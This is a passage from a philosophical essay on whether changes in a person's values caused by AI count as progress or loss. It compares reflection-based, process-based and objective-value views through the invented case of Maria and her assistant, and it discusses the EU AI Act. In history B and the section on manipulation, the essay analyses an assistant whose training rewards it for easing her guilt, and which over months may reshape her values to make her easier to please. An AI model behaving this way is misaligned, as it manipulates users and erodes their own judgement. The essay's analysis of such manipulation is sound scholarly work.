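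### Can the preferences about change also change?

Ashton and Franklin concede that their proposal may not end manipulation. A recommender could aim to change a user's meta-preferences, her preferences about her own preferences, and then change the rest with her permission. They don't know how easy this would be, but they think meta-preferences are fairly stable. A nearby fast-food restaurant, for example, may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But a chronic illness can alter even meta-preferences, and two years of daily conversation might too.

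Appealing to still higher-order preferences doesn't help, because those can change too. The obvious solution is to use the preferences about change that Maria had before she met the assistant, which would prevent the company from gradually talking her into giving permission. But people can also have bad preferences about how their values should form. A girl whose family taught her never to read anything their minister had not approved may sincerely want to form her views that way, until a novel changes her mind at sixteen. In 1835 postmasters in the American South stopped delivering abolitionist pamphlets, and many slaveholders would no doubt have said that they didn't want to form their opinions by reading them.

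Still, people seem to agree more about acceptable processes than about values. A slaveholder and an abolitionist would both be outraged at being drugged into a new opinion, and hardly anyone wants to get a conviction from a liar. This agreement makes the refined view considerably more useful than a veto over outcomes, even though it can also protect bad values.

### What Maria would have agreed to

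If the earlier Maria has a veto over the outcome, her change is a loss in all three histories. If she has a say only over the process, whether it is a loss depends on what she would have accepted at the start.

In history A, the assistant gave Maria true information and arguments she could check. She would probably have agreed to this, since people with firm convictions usually expect them to survive a fair discussion. But some people think that what they owe their parents isn't open to discussion, and if Maria was one of them, even history A was a loss on this view.

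In history B, her answer would depend on how the process was described. She agreed to talk to an assistant about her parents, but she would surely have refused if she had known that it would come to favour whatever replies eased her guilt. The fuller description should count because it would have changed her answer, so on this view history B was a loss.

In history C, where Maria changed along with everyone around her, nobody could have asked for her consent. We can still ask whether she would have agreed to let her values follow those of her family and neighbours, and she might well have said no. But this same process is presumably how she first came to believe that children owe their parents care in person. If she rejects the process, she also has less reason to trust the value she wants to protect.

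## The view that ideal reflection decides

The slaveholder who avoids his Quaker neighbour might have turned against slavery if he had kept visiting and thought honestly about what he learned. If so, he already had reasons to change, although he didn't know it.

This suggests another standard. A change in someone's values is progress if her earlier self, better informed and thinking well, would have reached or accepted the new values. This hypothetical approval is *idealised endorsement*, and it counts even if she never gives it. Many philosophers define a person's good in a similar way. In the philosopher Dale Dorsey's summary, what is good for her depends on what she would desire with, say, full information or full experience.

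Ideal reflection improves on later approval because it starts from Maria as she was before her first conversation with the assistant. It also gives the right result for Beth, whom psychologists turned into a contented killer, because the old Beth probably wouldn't have come to enjoy cruelty by learning more facts and thinking harder. Unlike a veto for the earlier values, it allows that the earlier Maria might have been wrong about what she owed her parents.

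### Three procedures

Applying the standard requires saying what "thinking well" involves. The political philosopher John Rawls offered a procedure called reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out its steps. A person begins with her considered judgements, those she makes when she is calm, reasonably well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. Maria might judge that she shouldn't leave her mother alone on her birthday, and that a friend who emigrated did his parents no wrong. She then looks for principles that would explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she can revise either. In the "wide" version she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgements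 agree. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the wide version, but a person can get closer to it.

In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that we imagine an adviser who is the person herself without her limitations. Maria's adviser would be Maria with full knowledge of her circumstances and psychology, a perfect imagination and no errors of reasoning. We then ask what this improved Maria would want the actual Maria to want if she were about to take her place. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie isn't thirsty for anything in particular, but he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

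The most ambitious procedure covers all of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a future superintelligent AI, before acting on our behalf, should work out roughly what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would model each person's mind and predict how their wishes would develop. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in this sense he wants box B. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become a man who hates nobody, the AI would give weight to that hope.

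The AI would also track how reliable each prediction is. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, "muddle" for how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. The AI would then look for strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes. In his first account of the rules, it would need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. A better procedure could also replace this one if humanity's extrapolated wishes favored it.

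Yudkowsky says a friend shouldn't extrapolate your wishes beyond the point where you would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of running each other's lives. So Maria's brother can't overrule her by claiming to know what she would believe after a thousand years of thought.

### Can one adviser know every life?

Railton's adviser has to know what Maria's possible lives would be like. In 1988, David Velleman objected to a related theory by Richard Brandt, arguing that full information doesn't produce a single state of mind because the same facts can be presented in many ways. A nurse's log and a home video of the same afternoon might inform Maria equally well about her mother but move her quite differently. If the adviser's wishes depend on how the facts are presented, someone has to choose how to present them.

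David Sobel argued in 1994 that knowing what a life is like often requires living it, and that some lives can't be combined in one memory. For example, part of what an Amish woman's life is like is not knowing what other lives her society offers, so an adviser who remembers those lives can't experience hers as she does. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then look back on the Amish life as someone who knows hundreds of others, and it is doubtful that she could still appreciate it properly. Sobel adds that such an adviser might regard any ordinary human life as we regard life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person she advises would be better off dead.

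In 1995, Connie Rosati questioned the adviser's authority. To see the good in a way of life, a person needs a suitable character. A restless person could spend a hundred slow afternoons with elderly parents without learning what a patient person sees in those afternoons. An adviser who could appreciate every life would need traits that no actual person combines. Even if this adviser were very wise, Maria could fairly ask why a stranger's wishes should settle what matters to her.

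A defender of this view can require less than full information. Maria needs to understand life with frequent visits and life without them, both of which she has now lived, but she doesn't need to understand Amish life. This restriction keeps the adviser recognisable, but someone must decide which information is relevant, and a different decision could produce a different adviser.

### Too many ideal selves

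In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to build a world of tiny mirrored machines computing something the ordinary Joe Carlsmith can't understand. Ordinary Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies, but "Galaxy Joe" tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe could be far wiser than Joe, or he could have become an alien who started out as Joe.

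Carlsmith criticises the theory that things are valuable for a person *because* an ideal version of her would value them. On that theory, the method of idealisation determines which values are right, so people must choose the method on some basis other than whether it leads to the right values.

The facts alone don't seem to be enough. Someone who knows everything about nursing, loneliness and her own career may still be torn between her parents and her work, if she values each for its own sake. She also can't learn from the facts how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition.

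Perhaps we could choose the method using Maria's present preferences about reflection. But she may be just as torn about those, or they may be bad ones, like those of the girl who wanted to read only what her minister had approved. Saying that the girl wouldn't want this after *ideal* reflection is circular, since we need the method to know what she would want after ideal reflection. We could instead choose a method that Maria would endorse after going through it, but that test is very easy to pass. Anyone able to brainwash her could presumably also convince her that the brainwashing had helped her see clearly.

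Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose an altruist learns that it would convert him too. If ideal reflection includes reading the novel, his ideal self is an egoist; if it doesn't, his ideal self may remain an altruist. He would defend the altruist as his ideal self before reading it and the egoist afterwards.

Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves can advise us, but that each of us has to choose which to trust, and partly creates herself by choosing. That may be a good way to live, but it is less useful as a standard for judging Maria's change, because the old and new Maria could each choose an ideal self who agrees with her. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, can answer this argument by calling a method of reflection good when it tends to discover those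 facts. But then the facts determine whether a change is legitimate, and reflection is only a way of finding them.

### Three convictions in two orders

Rawls accepted that one person might have several possible equilibria, and that the course of her reflection might affect which one she reaches. This could happen even if she made no mistake about the facts.

Daniel has never thought hard about what he owes his parents. He holds three convictions, and each has a number showing how reluctant he is to give it up.

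- **Duty (5):** adult children owe their parents care in person.
- **Consent (4):** nobody owes a service that he never agreed to provide.
- **Results (6):** what matters in care is its quality, whoever provides it.

Duty conflicts with Consent, because no child agrees to be born to his parents. It also conflicts with Results, because under Duty it matters who provides the care. Consent and Results are compatible. Whenever an argument makes Daniel notice a conflict between two convictions he still holds, he gives up the lighter one. The heavier one gains 2 points, because he trusts it more after it survives a challenge.

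| | Duty | Consent | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| **Order 1:** Duty against Consent | 7 | given up | 6 |
| then Duty against Results | 9 | given up | given up |
| **Order 2:** Duty against Results | given up | 4 | 8 |
| then Duty against Consent | given up | 4 | 8 |

Daniel hears the same two arguments and follows the same rule in both orders. In the first, he ends up believing he must care for his parents himself. In the second, he ends up believing he never owed them this and that a good nurse would do just as well. Going over the arguments again changes neither belief, because the first Daniel would compare Duty at 9 with abandoned convictions at 6 and 4, while the second would compare Results at 8 with Duty at 5.

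The order matters here because a conviction gains 2 points by surviving a challenge. If it gained less than 1, Duty would lose to Results in both orders. Daniel could then take Consent back, since he gave it up only because of Duty, and he would end up with the same convictions in either order. So a critic might call the extra points a bias that ideal reflection should remove. But it seems reasonable to trust a conviction more once it has stood up to criticism, and the idea of thinking well doesn't determine how much more.

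Daniel could also wait to hear every argument before revising anything. This is easy with two arguments, and Results would win, but it is harder with thousands because people often can't appreciate one argument until another has changed their minds.

Expertise may not help much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and framing of questions influenced the judgements of professional philosophers. Neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that people who know about such effects can allow for them. This works if they can tell what they would have thought had the questions come in a different order, but often they can't.

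### When an AI leads the reflection

An AI could make reflection much better by supplying facts, noticing contradictions and continuing for longer than a human friend would. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that people may one day be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each with a different starting point or method. Before acting on his conclusion, Daniel could then find out that it depended on the order of the arguments.

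But an AI that guides someone's reflection also chooses what to raise first. That choice could lead Daniel to either set of values, even if the AI said nothing false and left out neither argument. This could happen without anyone intending it. In history B, where the company trained the assistant on Maria's satisfaction ratings, training would favour whichever order eased her guilt. If she then asked the assistant whether she had thought it through properly, the same training would influence its answer.

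One test Carlsmith discusses, from a conversation with the researcher Carl Shulman, is whether the persuasion would have worked for any conclusion. If a speaker could have convinced you of anything, then his convincing you of a particular view is no evidence that it's right. So if the assistant could just as easily have talked Maria into daily visits, we should be suspicious of her new values. But people also grow attached to whatever town they grew up in, and few of us would call that brainwashing. The test also fails to flag the egoist novel, which persuades only because of what it says.

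People's choice of adviser also matters. Forethought points out that politicians generally choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. If people choose AI advisers the same way, years of assisted reflection might only give them better arguments for what they already believed.

### Would careful people come to agree?

None of this would matter much if all reasonable reflection led to the same conclusions. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, argues that we shouldn't expect it to. It is part of the *Better Futures* series on how humanity might reach a future close to the best possible one.

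Moorhouse and MacAskill think the moral agreement we see today is weak evidence that people would agree after long reflection. People with very different ultimate aims all want health and wealth, because both are useful for almost anything. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support curing a disease, but with much more powerful technology they might try to create very different kinds of lives. Agreement can also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church ended polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Finally, hardly anyone has reflected for very long. Two people who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but can be far apart after a hundred miles, and moral views may likewise diverge with more reflection.

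Moorhouse and MacAskill then consider different views about the nature of morality. If there are independent moral facts, careful people are more likely to agree about them, but the facts might be so strange that few people would want to act on them. If there are no such facts, it is hard to see why people with different starting points and methods would end up with the same values. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, could disagree about which experiences are best. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open questions "free parameters" and think shared human preferences are far too imprecise to settle them all.

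This is a good argument against exact agreement, which matters to them because they think small differences in values could make a future lose most of what it might be worth. The question about Maria requires much less precise agreement, since two people can disagree about the best possible experience and still agree that nobody should abandon her parents.

A simulation gives a separate reason for doubt. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled a community in which every member is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how the members deliberated, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. We can't infer from the model how real people would fare, but it shows that people can each reach a stable view without agreeing.

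In *Viatopia*, a follow-up essay from January 2026, MacAskill shifts his focus from the best end state for society to intermediate states from which people could still find it.

### Settling for partial agreement

One reply Carlsmith offers to his own objection is that "what I would value on reflection" may be vague in the same harmless way as "bald". Some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. His plausible ideal selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would devote a life to eating bricks or torturing cats. So it would be a mistake for him to do either, and he doesn't need to know which ideal self is the right one. Yudkowsky's first rules relied on a similar idea, requiring less agreement for a warning than for a positive instruction.

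Ideal reflection gives a modest test for changes in values. We imagine the person as she was before the change, reflecting by many reasonable methods and in many orders. The change was progress if nearly all of these lead her to accept it, and a loss if nearly all lead her to reject it. If the results are mixed, the test gives no answer. Someone still has to decide which methods are reasonable. But people who can't agree on the best method often agree in rejecting the worst, such as hearing only one side or reflecting while drunk, and that much agreement may be enough for a coarse question.

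Ideal reflection cannot always correct a bad starting point. Critics of reflective equilibrium point out that someone who began with a firm conviction that random killing is a duty might still hold it after making all his principles consistent. A slaveholder could likewise respond to every argument by revising his other beliefs to fit his support for slavery. A defender of the view can hope that such people are rare, and that most slaveholders had some sympathy that reflection could build on. But if a slaveholder had none, this view implies that giving up slavery would not have been progress for him.

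### Maria from both ends

To judge Maria's change, we can imagine her reflecting twice, once from her old values and once from her new ones. Each time, she learns the same facts, including how the assistant's makers trained it and how her parents spend the days she doesn't visit, and hears the same arguments in several orders.

The old Maria might learn that her father has always hated having her bathe him and would much prefer a nurse, while the new Maria might learn that her mother is well looked after but lonely. Both might well conclude that she owes her parents her company but not the cooking and the driving, and that every other Sunday is too little. In that case the change was partly progress and partly a loss. This is a guess about an invented woman, but a mixed verdict seems more believable than a simple yes or no.

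The old and new Maria might also reach different conclusions. Suppose the old Maria keeps her conviction through every argument, in every order, while the new Maria never finds a reason to take it up again. Under this standard the change is a loss, because the earlier starting point has priority. If the old Maria's conclusions depend on the order of the arguments, as Daniel's do, the standard doesn't settle whether the change is a loss.

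Whichever of these is true, it is true of all three histories, because Maria starts and finishes with the same values in each. The histories differ only as evidence of what ideal reflection would have found. History A provides some evidence, because she checked true information and argued back, which is a fair approximation of good reflection. History B provides much less, because the assistant learned to ease her guilt, and so does history C, because she changed along with everyone around her. But if the old Maria would have reached her new values by thinking well, they were progress even in history B. She might still be angry when she found out how the assistant had led her there, but under this standard her anger would not count.

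## The view that the way the change came about decides

On this view, whether a change of values is acceptable depends on how it came about. So if Maria became angry on learning how her assistant had come to soothe her guilt in history B, her anger would be relevant to judging the change.

The question is whether Maria's own judgement produced the change. This differs from asking what she would have agreed to earlier, because people sometimes agree to terrible processes. Philosophers usually discuss the question in terms of autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong. An autonomous change can therefore still be for the worse.

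### Ann and Beth

When psychologists turn a sweet woman into a contented killer, it is hard to tell how much of our horror is about the killing. Another story, from Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, involves no killing and a different Beth. Ann is a philosopher who works extraordinarily long hours and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that many things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's priorities with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her priorities if she thinks them over.

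Nobody dies in this story, and there is nothing wrong with valuing philosophy. Yet most readers want to say that Ann's devotion to it is her own and Beth's isn't. Their present values are the same, so those values can't explain the difference. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) calls such pairs psychological twins and concludes that autonomy depends partly on a person's past.

Some philosophers have looked for a present defect in the brainwashed twin, such as an inability to examine her new values. Weimer replies that brainwashers don't have to damage her ability to reflect. They can make the new values so central to her character that she uses them to judge everything else and seldom thinks of judging them. Ann probably treats her own values in much the same way.

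Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, spells out what is wrong with a history like Beth's. He is writing about responsibility for actions rather than autonomy, but the two are close. A person isn't responsible for an action, he argues, if four things are true together:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she didn't consent, suddenly and radically transformed them.
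4. The transformation left her unable to act otherwise, or able to do so only because of values that the manipulators had also supplied.

Mele requires only that a person lack a history of this kind, not that she have a good one, because he can imagine someone with no history at all. In his example, Athena comes into existence by magic as an adult, with beliefs, values and the power to drop any of them. If such a being is possible, he sees no reason why her values couldn't be her own from the first moment.

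These four conditions fit Beth but not Maria. Maria's values changed over two years, which isn't sudden, so anyone who objects to history B needs a test that also covers slow changes.

### Christman's three conditions

The philosopher John Christman offers one. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, begins by admitting that no person is self-made. Everyone's values come from influences, so it would be useless to ask whether a value came from outside. He asks instead how the person stood towards the process that gave it to her, or how she would have stood if she had noticed it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions, which apply to one desire or value at a time. In plainer words:

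1. She did not resist the development of the value when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational, and she did not deceive herself.

The first condition concerns how a person's values changed, not what they became. Few people watch their values form, so we usually have to apply the condition's hypothetical half. In history B, that means imagining Maria noticing month by month that comforting replies were crowding out uncomfortable ones, and asking whether she would have put up with it.

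The second condition covers cases where the manipulation itself removes the person's resistance. Someone under hypnosis doesn't resist the hypnotist, and if the dean had told his brainwashers to remove Beth's objection to brainwashing first, her lack of resistance would have proved nothing.

Christman deliberately keeps the third condition weak, asking only that a person's beliefs not plainly contradict each other and that her preferences not be circular. He thinks a test that demanded objectively good reasons would no longer reflect the judgements real people make or describe *self*-government.

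He also refuses to draw up a list of forbidden processes. For any process that a critic says destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. A novice monk might ask his abbot to shape his tastes for him, and a rule against this would overrule the monk for the sake of his own autonomy. But the girl who wants to read only what her minister has approved could make the same request. To tell the two cases apart, we have to know whether her upbringing stopped her from thinking about it, which is often very hard to find out.

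Such tests may also assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, a worry Christman takes up in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*. Even with a full transcript, Maria might not be able to tell what moved her.

### Values a person can no longer drop

A good beginning isn't enough either. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she believed and wants to stop, but can't. Alice developed her craving autonomously, since the experiment was her own idea, but she is no longer autonomous in having it.

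A value can be a person's own even if she can't get rid of it. When Martin Luther told his judges that he could do no other, he probably meant it, and nobody concludes that his convictions belonged to someone else. In 1993 Mele therefore proposed the weaker condition that a person must be able to drop the value *if* she rationally judges that she should.

Weimer thinks this is too weak, and he imagines a second addict to show why. She has enormous willpower and a place waiting at a clinic, so she could stop if she decided to. But the drug prevents her from thinking sensibly about whether to stop, and she never decides to. Weimer concludes that a person must also be able to recognise when something new is a reason to reconsider, and to reconsider rationally. If someone had shown Luther good evidence that his favourite passages of the Bible were recent forgeries, and he had been unable to take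 it in, we would begin to doubt that he governed his convictions.

Weimer's addition helps us judge Maria's case. Suppose her father mentions that her mother cries on the Sundays when nobody comes. Maria might be shaken and wonder whether she has got something wrong. Or she might mention it to her assistant that evening, feel better by bedtime and not think of it again. In the second case, she has lost some control over her values, even if nothing was wrong with how she acquired them.

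### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

People who object to history B often call it manipulation, but they don't agree on what manipulation is. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. Secrecy separates this from persuasion and coercion. A manager who wants her staff to stay late can offer them overtime pay or threaten to sack them. The threat may leave them only one acceptable choice, but they know what she is doing and make that choice themselves. On this definition, she would be manipulating them only if she influenced their decision without their noticing.

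Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also think manipulation probably has to be covert. If a person knows about an influence, they call it persuasion when she meaningfully assents to it and coercion when she doesn't.

Guilt trips don't fit either description. Suppose Maria's mother sighs down the phone that she'll manage on her own, as usual. Maria sees what her mother is doing and resents it, but drives over anyway. Her mother has neither given her a new reason to come nor threatened her. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, mention guilt trips as a reason not to tie manipulation too closely to secrecy, though they still think secrecy is a good rough sign of manipulation.

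Some philosophers of technology define manipulation without requiring secrecy. On one such account, influence is manipulative when whoever exerts it doesn't care whether it shows people good reasons. This fits history B fairly well, because the training rewarded replies that eased Maria's guilt whether or not she had any reason to feel less guilty. It would still fit if the company had explained its training on the sign-up page. Benn and Lazar (2021) argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that the objection from manipulation is stronger against the structure in which automated influence takes place than against a single interaction.

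Nobody at the company meant to change Maria's values, so it is also unclear who the manipulator was. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking at the AI system itself, and separate its incentives from its intent. A system has an incentive to do something if doing so would raise its reward during training. It has an intent if we can best understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness. One proposed sign of intent is that the system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

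This distinction allows two versions of history B. If the training scored each reply separately, the assistant had an incentive to comfort Maria that night but none to change what she valued a year later, so her new values were a side effect. If the training counted her ratings over many months, the assistant could also gain by making her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues warn that a longer horizon gives a system more opportunities for such manipulation. The second version is more alarming, but the process was bad in both because Maria's judgement about her parents did not decide the matter.

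### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann's standard of self-determination doesn't depend on finding a manipulator. She also asks how far the person could still slow, stop or redirect the process.

Ammann explains the standard with three people who all end up loving jazz. One dozes off at a concert but suspects his friend hears something in the music that he can't. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and in time he hears it too. He could have given up at any point. This is aspiration in Agnes Callard's sense.

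Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz. It uses psychological techniques and drugs to make every member love the music. She may have gone to the first meetings freely, but after that the cult's methods exploited her psychology and she had little say in what happened to her.

Finley has no particular opinion of jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it. A few weeks later they are obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz. Ammann leaves this case undecided. Finley was a passive viewer with no prior inkling that jazz was worth loving, the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But the recommender interfered with Finley's control far less than the cult interfered with Elsa's.

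These examples don't help much in deciding where to draw the line, because the drugs make Elsa's case too easy. Without the drugs, she is a woman who made new friends and came to share their tastes, which happens to almost everyone who moves to a new town.

The ability to stop is also a less reliable test than it seems. Finley could have closed the app on any evening but had no particular reason to, and Weimer's strong-willed addict could have gone to the clinic. Being able to stop helps little unless the person can notice that something is happening to her. Some good processes also don't let a person stop. A drinker might sign himself into a clinic that locks its doors for the first week because he knows he will want to leave.

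### Upbringing, antidepressants and a button for peace

Upbringing is the most common way of acquiring values, but it does badly by Ammann's standard because a four-year-old doesn't determine the process and can't redirect it. Ammann acknowledges this and lists parenting and education among the cases she still has to work through. Christman's first condition isn't much easier to apply, because the small child has no view of the process and the adult's view is partly a product of it. A defender of this view can say that we should judge an upbringing by what it leaves the child able to do later. For example, parents who teach a child to say grace and also to ask questions leave her able to question that value later and give it up.

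Antidepressants raise the opposite problem. They can chemically change what a person cares about without giving her any reasons, yet most people think taking them is acceptable. Mele's theory allows for this because it makes an exception when a person arranges to bypass her own judgement. Christman also says that if someone can't reflect on her motives without therapy, she needs therapy to make autonomy possible. Presumably, antidepressants can be necessary for the same reason.

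But a patient who agrees to treatment for low mood hasn't agreed to everything the drug might do. Suppose it lifts her depression but also makes her indifferent to her religion. If the indifference troubles her, she can talk to her doctor and stop taking the drug. But if the drug also keeps her from being troubled by the change, she will never want to stop, even though she is free to.

The last test of this view is a good value produced by a bad process. If a button could instantly turn everyone in the world against war, Ammann's standard would forbid pressing it, because nobody would have determined the change or been able to halt it. Someone whose children live near a front line will find this hard to accept. Ammann grants that her standard will sometimes rule out changes that would be good from several points of view, but she thinks giving it up would risk much worse.

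Suppose someone has already pressed the button. The view doesn't require anyone to press another to bring the wars back, since that would be a second change of the same kind. The new pacifists' values may also become truly their own, even though the change was illegitimate. In Mele's developed theory, a value counts as compelled only if the person both acquired it in a way that bypassed her control and can't now practically shed it. Pacifism wouldn't be compelled in people who later examine it, could abandon it, and decide to keep it.

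### Where the reflecting standards came from

In history A, Maria weighed arguments about what children owe their parents. To do so she needed standards for telling good arguments from bad ones, which she got from her parents, her school and the people she grew up with. If those standards must also have come from an acceptable process, the view faces the regress that Cyr used against requiring control over one's own character. The philosopher Galen Strawson draws the more drastic conclusion that free action is impossible for anyone.

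Christman tries to stop the regress by requiring only that nothing inhibited the person's reflection, instead of requiring another approval. But he also points out, against a rival theory, that brainwashers could condition someone so thoroughly that she goes on developing her whole life along the lines they set. She would reflect smoothly and often, using standards they gave her. To say that something inhibited her reflection, we need an idea of what uninhibited reflection is like, and we can't get that idea by examining her mind.

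The philosopher Michael McKenna doubts that the origin of a person's values matters at the beginning of life. In a passage that Mele quotes, he says it is "just dumb luck what values they start with", because children have no control over this either way. Mele replies with the example of Mickey, a kind little boy who is about to become responsible for his actions for the first time. Overnight, manipulators give him the values of a little rascal, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. Most people feel it would be unfair to blame him. Mele suggests this is because Mickey had already shaped his values a little by learning from what he did, and because he would almost certainly have behaved well if the manipulators had left him alone.

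The case of Mickey shows that tampering can matter even at that age, but not that an ordinary childhood is any less a matter of luck. Defenders of the view can reasonably claim, at most, that some processes leave more room for a person's own judgement than others, and that we can often tell which. That is enough to distinguish changing someone's values by patient argument from changing them with a drug, but it doesn't show that anyone builds her values from nothing.

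### Is autonomy something a person has alone?

Relational accounts of autonomy object to the idea that people examine their own minds alone. People learn to reflect by talking to others, and they keep the habit partly because others question them. Baumann (2008) says that a theory of autonomy has to fit the facts of our social existence and describe a condition worth having. On a relational account, dependence on other people doesn't in itself threaten autonomy, and Maria's upbringing made her able to judge for herself at all. Her autonomy depends on whether her relationships support or weaken that ability.

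Milder relational accounts treat other people as causes of autonomy. Stronger ones hold that certain relationships are part of what autonomy is. On the stronger accounts, a servant whose employer decides where she goes and whom she meets lacks autonomy, even if she has thought about her position and likes it. This explains why her contentment isn't enough to make her autonomous, but it can be insulting, for example to a nun who has freely chosen obedience and is told that she doesn't govern her own life.

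Frankfurt's followers give the hard-line answer that Beth's new love of philosophy is as much her own as Ann's. They can say that our discomfort is really about what the dean did to her. McKenna (2021), in *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, also questions how much weight to give to intuitions about cases like Mele's, which are unlike anything we have experienced.

The hard line may be right about whether the new values are the person's own, but that doesn't make the change acceptable, as with the Beth who became a killer. We can therefore judge a value change caused by AI without settling whose values they are afterwards.

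### Where European law draws the line

Legislators, like developers who write their own rules on influence, need tests that someone can apply from outside. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which Franklin and colleagues quote, covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It covers them only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. The final Act of 2024 kept these main elements, and the ban has applied since February 2025.

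Like this view, the law begins with how the change came about, but it then adds behaviour and harm. Adding them makes practical sense, because a court can establish that someone emptied her savings account much more easily than that her own judgement no longer guided her decisions.

Franklin and colleagues think the Act's focus on behaviour leaves a gap. A system could distort what people want now but change what they do only years later, when it would be very hard to connect the two. They propose that the Act should also prohibit systems that purposefully and materially distort people's *preferences*, which they define as any conscious or unconscious liking or disliking. They also want an "informed decision" to require that the person understands how the AI is influencing that decision.

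Their proposal would bring the law closer to addressing value change, but it would be hard to enforce. Nearly every recommender system changes what its users like, so a regulator would have to decide which changes are distortions. Comparing users with what they would have become without the system doesn't settle this. Carroll and colleagues ask whether "without the system" should mean random recommendations, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

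The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. They distinguish it from manipulation by its openness and respect for people's autonomy, roughly the features that philosophers argue about.

The Act's ban probably wouldn't cover History B. Maria's parents might count as other people who suffered harm, and the Act's preamble says that a company need not have intended the harm. But a court would have to find that many kind replies amounted to a purposefully manipulative technique, and that this technique caused significant harm through a decision Maria made so gradually that she couldn't say when she made it.

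### Three histories, three answers

History A passes Christman's test because Maria paid attention to how her mind was changing, looked things up, argued back and could have dropped the subject whenever she liked. She was tired and may have given some of the arguments more credit than they deserved, but that would probably be no worse than what most people do, and Christman requires only minimal rationality and an absence of self-deception.

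History B fails Christman's first condition, because Maria would very likely have resisted if she had noticed that her assistant was giving her whatever eased her guilt. It may also fail the second, because the assistant kept relieving the guilt that might have made her stop and think. She could have closed the app on any evening, but like Finley she had no idea that there was anything to stop.

History C is unclear. Nobody bypassed Maria's judgement or hid anything from her. She took on the values of the people around her, which is presumably how she got her old ones too. But she didn't determine the process in any strong sense, and resisting it would have made her the only person she knew who still visited every day. A relational account makes the case look somewhat worse, because the neighbours who used to ask after her mother were among the people who might have made her reconsider.

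## The view that some values are better whoever approves of them

Chuck, whose values the psychologists copied into Beth, came to love cruelty by his own efforts. Suppose nobody deceived or pressured him, and he could have stopped at any point. He approved of the change beforehand, he still approves of it, and his own judgement produced it. Someone who relies on ideal reflection can hope that a better-informed Chuck would have disapproved, but perhaps he wouldn't have.

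On this view, Chuck changed for the worse because cruelty is worse than kindness. People who hold this view can still care how a change came about and think that brainwashing wrongs its victim. But they deny that a good process or sincere approval is enough to make the new values good.

Most people would probably agree about Chuck. In less extreme cases, it is harder to say which values are better without just listing one's own opinions. Some philosophers start from what a human life needs to go well, and others from what moral progress has consisted in.

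### What people need, whether or not they want it

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, things that every person should be able to do or be. They include being healthy, using one's imagination, having attachments to other people, and playing. Nussbaum admits that many women throughout history have not wanted some of these things for themselves. She concludes that some of people's preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

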